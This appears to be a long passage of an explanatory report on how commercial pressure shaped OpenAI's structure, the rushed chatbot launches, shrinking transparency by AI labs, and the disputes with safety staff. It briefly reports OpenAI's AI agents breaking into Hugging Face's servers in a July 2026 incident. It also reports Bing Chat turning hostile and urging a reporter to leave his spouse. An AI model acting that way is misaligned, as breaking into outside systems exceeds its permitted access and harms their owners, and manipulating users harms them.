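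Brockman replied on January 31 with a proposal to expand OpenAI. He called the moral high ground its biggest tool, and said that to keep it they should try their "best to remain a non-profit" and refuse to endanger the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he reported that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

Musk left the board in February 2018, telling staff that he would pursue AI at Tesla. OpenAI thus lost its largest donor. It also had to compete with Tesla for staff, since Musk told Zilis that month that he meant to move three or four people there from OpenAI.

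### The capped-profit company

A month later Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on an investment with a capped return. Four or five large companies were interested, and would accept a cap of 50 times their money "just for access reasons". By the end of August Altman had a term sheet, in which OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they should think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Birchall was unconvinced and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". In December Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

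The new company, OpenAI LP, started in March 2019 as a partnership under the nonprofit's control. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff, and that no existing legal structure it knew of suited both that need and its mission. Most of OpenAI's roughly 100 employees moved to the partnership. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, each with a negotiated limit on returns. The first investors, including Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower limits. Any returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

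For a first-round investment of $10 million, the cap would work like this:

| Total return on the stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

An investment has to grow by about 58% a year for ten years to reach 100 times its original value. Until it reaches that cap, its owner gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap would therefore limit first-round investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded enormously, and it gave them little reason to care less about early revenue.

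Resisting investors was mainly the board's job, and OpenAI gave it several protections:

- The partnership's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their financial stake.
- The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and owed its own duties to the nonprofit alone.
- Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time.
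- Directors with stakes could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.
- OpenAI could put all of its cash back into research and owed investors no profit.

Altman later told Musk that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it.

These rules let the board refuse investors, but OpenAI would still need investors for its next funding round. OpenAI had also written the rules itself and reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes". In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Irpan asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the 100-fold cap to 1,000-fold, and whether directors with stakes might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 recapitalization.

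### Microsoft's first billion

When Altman sent Musk a draft of the March announcement, he mentioned that OpenAI was already discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment". The draft, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, described OpenAI as open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" before it had built AGI. OpenAI cut those words before publication and instead said it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to create a return once it had built safe AGI.

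Four months later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work, would do so to fund AGI, and would refuse any license that went against the mission. Microsoft was not part of the first round with its 100-fold limit, and OpenAI declined to give Fortune full details of Microsoft's terms. In October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019).

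OpenAI had no chatbot to release in 2019, and these documents don't show investors pressing it to release anything early. But it now had backers who could profit from its technology and a large company ready to sell it.

### Need or gain

OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, argues that it took on investors because its mission needed billions of dollars, which a nonprofit could not raise. Sutskever's 2017 memo, Karpathy's figures and Musk's emails support this explanation. Musk's emails are especially good evidence because he wrote them years before he sued OpenAI.

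However, OpenAI needed the money less urgently than it later suggested. It took on investors because of what it expected to spend, while it could still pay its bills. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that the founders had realized in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". But Sutskever estimated at the time that it would need under $10 billion of hardware in total, and Musk was the one who wrote of billions a year, in December 2018. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", though even $150 million was more than donors gave the nonprofit in total, by OpenAI's figures. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

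OpenAI also still had potential donors. In September 2017 Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. A gift of that size would have covered most of OpenAI's spending in 2018, but only 1% of the cost of a $10 billion data center.

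Musk says that Altman and Brockman took on investors to enrich themselves. The best evidence for this is Brockman's private journal. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote in September 2017 that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Reports disagree about when he wrote the entry. Local News Matters places it in August, during the negotiations, when everyone was discussing shares in a company that Musk also wanted. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Musk had heard that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would look much worse for Brockman.

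Brockman and Sutskever had also admitted a financial motive to Musk. They wrote in their September 20 email that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged him over control sooner. Brockman eventually received a stake worth close to $30 billion without investing any money.

On November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" complain that they had not been honest with him. He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI argues in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman was weighing conditions Musk had set for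 more funding, and that he and Sutskever never accepted them. That fits the longer extracts, in which Brockman also considers staying a nonprofit with much more money. Still, Brockman and Sutskever preferred a b-corp six weeks after Zilis had passed on their wish to continue with the nonprofit.

The case that Altman was motivated by personal gain is weaker. In August 2018 he told Musk that he expected to take no equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI built something valuable that wasn't AGI. In 2017 his co-founders had complained about him over the title of chief executive, which he got in 2019. Musk made the clearest demand for control that appears in the documents, but he didn't get it.

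Musk and OpenAI each chose which evidence to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted his wish in September 2017 for OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published the rest of the sentence, in which Musk was asking how to turn OpenAI into "B-corp or C-corp or something". In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Miami Herald, *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*).

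OpenAI wanted outside investors because it needed compute. Competition for staff partly explains why its founders and staff should also own shares. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was "pretty much only" over pay. By then, OpenAI could no longer expect Musk to make up the difference.

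## 2022–2023: ChatGPT and the rush to release rival products

In 2022, the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. She testified that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming. She wrote in her notes that he had told employees Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion. GeekWire drew this account from more than 200 documents in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and building up its business with large companies, though ChatGPT, the product that made it famous that autumn, was free.

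### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT early

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4, its next large model, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model, GPT-3.5, within two weeks. ChatGPT came out on November 30. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and thought user feedback would help improve GPT-4. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times for a February 2023 article that Khaleej Times reprinted.

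Two researchers who worked on ChatGPT, Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, have confirmed part of this account on the record. According to Techyes (2024), they recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, and that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with Altman's support. The claim that OpenAI was worried about competitors still rests on the anonymous sources.

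It is uncertain how much OpenAI knew about its rivals' plans. The Atlantic later reported, also citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had heard rumors that autumn about a chatbot at Anthropic. Anthropic did have one but had chosen not to release it. The chatbots rivals had already released were no reason to hurry, because Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days.

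OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. Altman called it an "early demo" on launch day, and Brockman later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it", as Willison (2025) recounts. If the anonymous accounts are right, the possibility of a rival's launch was enough to make OpenAI bring forward the release, even though ChatGPT's makers thought it unimpressive.

OpenAI's board had no chance to weigh that decision. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it from social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen that way. Shivon Zilis, another director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman replied that ChatGPT was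 a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed directors about the release. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the board as its main protection against pressure from investors, but the board can only provide that protection if directors know about a release beforehand.

### How fast use grew

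The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, is one of the least reliable. It came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison (2023) considered the Times's figure of 30 million much more reliable.

| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | More than 1 million sign-ups | OpenAI's announcement |
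| December 2022 | 2 million users | A post by Brockman, which Altman asked him to delete, according to two unnamed people |
| About two months after launch | More than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day | Two unnamed people |
| About two months after launch | 6 million daily users, with 50 million people turned away | Altman's text message to Nadella |
| About two months after launch | 100 million users | SimilarWeb's estimate |

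Altman's message is the best evidence because he was privately telling his largest investor how the product was doing. It also shows that OpenAI didn't have enough compute to serve more than 6 million users a day.

Each of those users cost OpenAI money. Altman wrote publicly that an average conversation cost "single-digit cents". At five cents each, 5 million conversations a day would cost about $1.75 million a week. In mid-January Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging. Altman said the only real reason to rush was the shortage of capacity, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella answered that sooner was best. The messages are milder than GeekWire's description of them as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT, and OpenAI already had its own reason to charge. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on February 1, about a week after Microsoft invested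 $10 billion.

### Google's "code red"

Google could have released a chatbot earlier. Its head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified in October 2023, at a US antitrust trial over the company's search business, that Google had held the technology back over "concerns about factuality and toxicity". The Justice Department argued that Google was protecting its search monopoly, and that how quickly it moved once Microsoft entered the market proved it could have acted sooner. Alba and Nylen (2023) covered both arguments in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*.

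Both explanations could be true. Google's search engine earned a great deal from advertising, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have earned less from the same users. Waiting therefore cost Google little, and may even have made it money, until OpenAI offered those users ChatGPT.

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, chief executive Sundar Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" and reassigned teams to build AI products before a conference in May. The Decoder reported that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Google was to add generative AI within months to every product with more than a billion users. Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to *Google is now the best at AI*, a summary by the aggregator Briefly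 that doesn't quote the denial.

WIRED reported that Google had given its chatbot team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. The magazine interviewed more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of the chatbot, told WIRED that the work had been "like sprinting a marathon" and that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

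The Times reported that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms from new products. A news article on Kowatek repeats this report. According to the Times, a company slide presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. An analysis by Google also found that its tools were worse at recognizing hateful, sexual or violent content than OpenAI said its own were. The green lane is the closest to direct evidence, in the reporting on Google that winter, that a rival's product weakened safety work. But it was a proposal, and the report doesn't establish how much time Google saved or which checks it dropped.

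### The Bard announcement

On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai announced Bard. Fortune (2023) described this as a test launch of an "experimental" service built on Google's language model LaMDA. Microsoft was due to present its AI search product the next day. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* called the announcement of Bard clearly rushed, since Google had no product to share with the public.

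In a promotional video, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on February 8, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed that day at $99.37 a share, down 7.68% from $107.64, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023).

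This fall of about $100 billion is often attributed to haste, but Reuters (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*) also attributed it to a disappointing Google event held the same day and fears of losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose 3% on its own announcement, according to The Conversation. A single day's share price can't show whether investors were punishing Google for a careless mistake, which would have given it a reason to take more care, or had decided that it was behind, which would have given it a reason to go faster.

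Google's executives denied that they had rushed. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, testified, "I don't think you can make that conclusion", and pointed out that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors (Verdict, 2023). But Pichai had told staff in March that news of Bard could leak once Google decided to give it to outside testers, so the company needed to present it first. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), a CNBC article based on a recording of the meeting, reports that employees had called the presentation "rushed" and "botched".

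Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, correctly told the same meeting that Bard "has not launched". Google asked its employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and correcting its answers, and opened it to the public later in March. The evidence that Google rushed the announcement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it released an untested product.

### Bing Chat

On February 7, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, and began admitting members of the public from a waiting list. The chatbot worked much like a search engine in short exchanges, but in long ones it could become hostile or declare its love for the user. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, it told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse for it.

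Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and it relaxed the limits slightly a few days later. The fault was embarrassing rather than dangerous, and the remedy was quick and easy. But users had found the problem within ten days, so Microsoft would probably have found it first in a longer trial that included long conversations.

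### What the head start was worth

The fear that ChatGPT would quickly destroy Google's search business turned out to be wrong. No witness at the 2023 antitrust trial testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, according to the judge's later ruling in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). Google had good reason to argue that they were, because a monopoly case is easier to defend if strong new competitors are arriving. By 2025 Google was still dominant, and AI-written summaries had increased the number of searches in the United States by 1.5 to 2%.

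Among chatbots, though, coming first mattered a great deal. Google estimated in March 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day and its own chatbot, by then called Gemini, 140 million. OpenAI had kept a lead of more than eight to one for over two years, even as Google's models rose to the top of public rankings. Speed was therefore rewarded more than it would have been if users moved to whichever model was best that month. OpenAI still did not feel secure, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025).

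### The months spent testing GPT-4

OpenAI didn't rush to release GPT-4, a more capable model. It was nearly ready in November 2022, according to the Times's sources, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 14, 2023. Labs publish a system card with a model to report safety tests and known risks. In GPT-4's, OpenAI wrote that it had been revising the model and its release plan since early August 2022 "to prepare for a safer launch". It said the safety research, risk assessment and revision took eight months in total.

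OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August to look for dangerous behavior in GPT-4. According to OpenAI, an early version of the model posed increased risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sold illegal goods. The company then trained the model to refuse certain requests and began monitoring how people used it.

Some testers thought this was not enough. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined GPT-4 for unexpected and risky abilities, called its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, said that hiring people to attack a model would not by itself make it safe. The Federation of American Scientists quoted both and noted that the released model would still agree to write a program rating people's attractiveness by gender and race. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made outside checks harder by withholding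 the model's size and training methods, partly because of competition.

Even so, OpenAI spent months on tests that it could have cut short while Google was hurrying to catch up. This is good evidence that labs don't always release a model as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up much income for safety. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had already planned to release the model in early 2023, so it kept to its schedule rather than adding time. It also had less to lose by waiting, because ChatGPT was already bringing in users with an older model and OpenAI could barely serve the ones it had.

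People had already been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks when OpenAI released it in March. Microsoft confirmed on the day of the release that Bing Chat had been running on the model from the start. An earlier, disputed test in India came up at the 2026 trial.

OpenAI had considered waiting longer to release GPT-4. It wrote in the model's system card that it was concerned about a race that would lower safety standards, and it hired forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

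## 2016–2026: Why the companies stopped publishing their methods

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced itself, Demis Hassabis of its rival DeepMind emailed Elon Musk to warn that OpenAI's plan to publish its work was a mistake. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger, and he linked to a blog post that made the argument at length. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. The exchange later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

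Ilya Sutskever replied that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

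In a 2016 email, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become more secretive in the future to prevent misuse, but should share everything in the meantime because this helped with recruitment. Competition for staff therefore gave OpenAI a reason to publish at the time. When OpenAI quoted the email against Musk in 2024, the quotation in the main text of its post ended just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI released the full email and others with the post, and sdan (2024) copied them.

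Competition soon became an argument against publishing. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy warned that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google. He reasoned that rivals could copy any published advance in algorithms "almost immediately", and that such advances were worth little without the computers to use them.

### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding information. OpenAI left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used to train it, the training method and the makeup of the data. It disclosed only that some of the data was publicly available and some was licensed from other companies.

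Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI was withholding the details primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. His answer is more believable because safety would have been the more flattering explanation. He also thought that openness would eventually be dangerous. When The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong", according to timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*.

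OpenAI still published a lot about GPT-4, including exam results, a long system card and an explanation of how it had predicted some of the model's abilities from much smaller training runs. It also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Critics quoted in the Verge article, which downes.ca excerpts, objected that withholding so much made it harder for others to develop safeguards against the threats such models pose.

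### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities have scored developers of foundation models on how much they disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that can be used to build many products. The developers scored include the frontier labs and companies with much smaller models. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to give the debate about openness a firmer basis and to encourage companies to share more.

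The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 cover what went into a company's main model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) gives GPT-4 no point on the indicator for training data size, and cites OpenAI's statement that it was withholding such details.

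*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had two team members score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. They agreed on 89.4% of their initial scores. Each company then saw its results and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
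|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) invited companies to submit their own reports, and 14 of the 19 it contacted did so. The reports included information the companies had never published.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers made several indicators stricter, and 55 of the 100 were new. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these companies the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

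Other findings are better evidence of growing secrecy. Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic, for example, submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information, including AI21 Labs, which had published its training compute and energy use the year before. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last.

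### Which motive explains which gap

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold different information for different reasons. They attribute silence about training data partly to copyright lawsuits, since a list of sources could help the people suing. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also think companies may withhold details about compute because they regard it as a competitive advantage. Publishing the results of risk tests could expose a company to claims from customers who are later harmed by those risks.

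What the companies published fits this explanation. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, which help sell the models, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

Fear of misuse explains less of this secrecy than competition does. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Neither kind of information would help a criminal much, although a rival could use an energy consumption figure to estimate how much compute a lab had. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, even though security would be an obvious reason to withhold that information. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which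 both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

IBM scored 95 and disclosed every item about how it built its model. Wan and colleagues conclude from such large differences that secrecy is mostly a company's own choice. But IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and a lab that has spent billions has far more to lose if a rival copies its methods. The companies whose models probably took the most compute to train also disclose the least about training them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into their models.

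### System cards that came late or not at all

A system card reveals little that a rival could copy, so a lab's need to protect its methods doesn't explain why one is missing. Three cases of missing cards from 2025 are well documented.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to users of its free chatbot. It did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card, with the release. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, but outside experts told TechCrunch that it contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

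OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI did publish a card the same week for o3, its more capable reasoning model, which somewhat supports this explanation. But OpenAI alone decided which of its models counted as frontier, and customers could build products on GPT-4.1 either way.

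xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and presented it as the most capable model in the world, so it couldn't have used OpenAI's explanation. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing it without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the release.

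None of these cases proves that a lab skipped its tests, and both Google and xAI's adviser said that the tests had taken place. The delays let each company earn money or gain users from a model before outsiders could check that claim. Writing up results takes staff time, which a lab in a hurry can save while still running the tests. That would be a milder effect of commercial pressure than dropping safety work, but outsiders can't tell which happened until the card appears.

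### Agreements that silenced former staff

Employees can sometimes tell the public what a company has left out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

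Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and removed the terms from its exit papers.

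An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have been enough to protect OpenAI's methods. A ban on criticism instead protects a company's reputation, including with customers and investors, and it covers even safety complaints that reveal no secrets.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included terms like OpenAI's, and said that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises not to impose terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising such concerns publicly. It also allows anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause to disclose that the clause exists.

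### Who may read Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The public version may leave out trade secrets, information that someone could use to cause harm, private details about individuals, and anything the law or a contract forbids Anthropic to disclose.

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the full text with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now must share the full text with at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grew.

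This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it weakens a check. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits something important. There may now be fewer of these employees, and Anthropic chooses who they are.

The July update also requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made a redaction and try to give a brief reason, as it had already done in its previous report. If a report covers models capable of automating AI research and the redactions are too extensive for outsiders to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the text with almost nothing removed. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms if they don't reveal confidential details. But the update also allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, so it's possible that nobody outside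 the company will read all of it.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

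The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

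Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests". The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

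OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say what the three had shared or which rule they had broken.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a rule on handling information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. Outsiders can't tell what happened here without knowing what information was shared and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, and neither is public. The claim that OpenAI put its commercial interests first therefore remains an allegation, and the finding that the researchers committed misconduct comes from an internal investigation whose evidence no outsider has seen. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees now have reason to be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

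### What secrecy does to safety

The most direct harm is that outsiders can't check a lab's claims. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and none of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much the two overlapped. Only IBM released enough for others to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but none let others reproduce it.

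Secrecy also prevents labs from learning from each other's failures. In late August 2026, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, so any developer of AI agents could look for the same behavior in its own systems. If OpenAI had kept the investigation to itself, each rival might have had to discover the problem through its own incident.

But some secrecy makes people safer. Sutskever's argument from 2016 still holds for information that would help someone build a dangerous model or get around a safeguard. Protecting methods may also relieve the pressure to release early. If rivals take longer to copy a model, its maker has more time to earn back its cost and can better afford another month of testing. In the 2013 race model, too, a larger lead can allow more precautions. But a company that falls behind because it can't copy the leader's methods has more reason to hurry.

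These arguments apply to different kinds of information. Training methods are valuable to rivals and sometimes to criminals. Safety test results and accident reports are much less valuable to either, if the lab removes instructions for causing harm. A lab could therefore keep its methods secret and still publish its safety results, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have both made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must:

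- publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than its release, that summarizes their assessment of those risks and the part outside evaluators played in it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
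- give the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they leave out. Under these rules, a large developer could not lawfully publish its risk assessment six weeks late, as xAI did with Grok 4. Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro might be more acceptable, because the act doesn't count a release made primarily to develop or evaluate a model. But that exception probably wouldn't cover an "experimental" model offered to the general public.

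SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. That protection doesn't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to reveal its training data, although another California law, AB 2013, requires a general summary of the data used to train generative AI.

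The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on their models the information they need. For the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, developers must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report before release. Much of this information goes to officials but not to the public.

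California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $600 million that a month's delay cost the lab in the earlier hypothetical. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

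## 2024–2026: Shorter safety testing and the lawsuits that followed

OpenAI spent about eight months testing and revising GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Fourteen months later, it tested GPT-4o, the next model for ChatGPT, for catastrophic risks in a single week. Dozens of lawsuits now accuse OpenAI of harming people with its chatbot, and several blame the shortened testing.

### One week for GPT-4o

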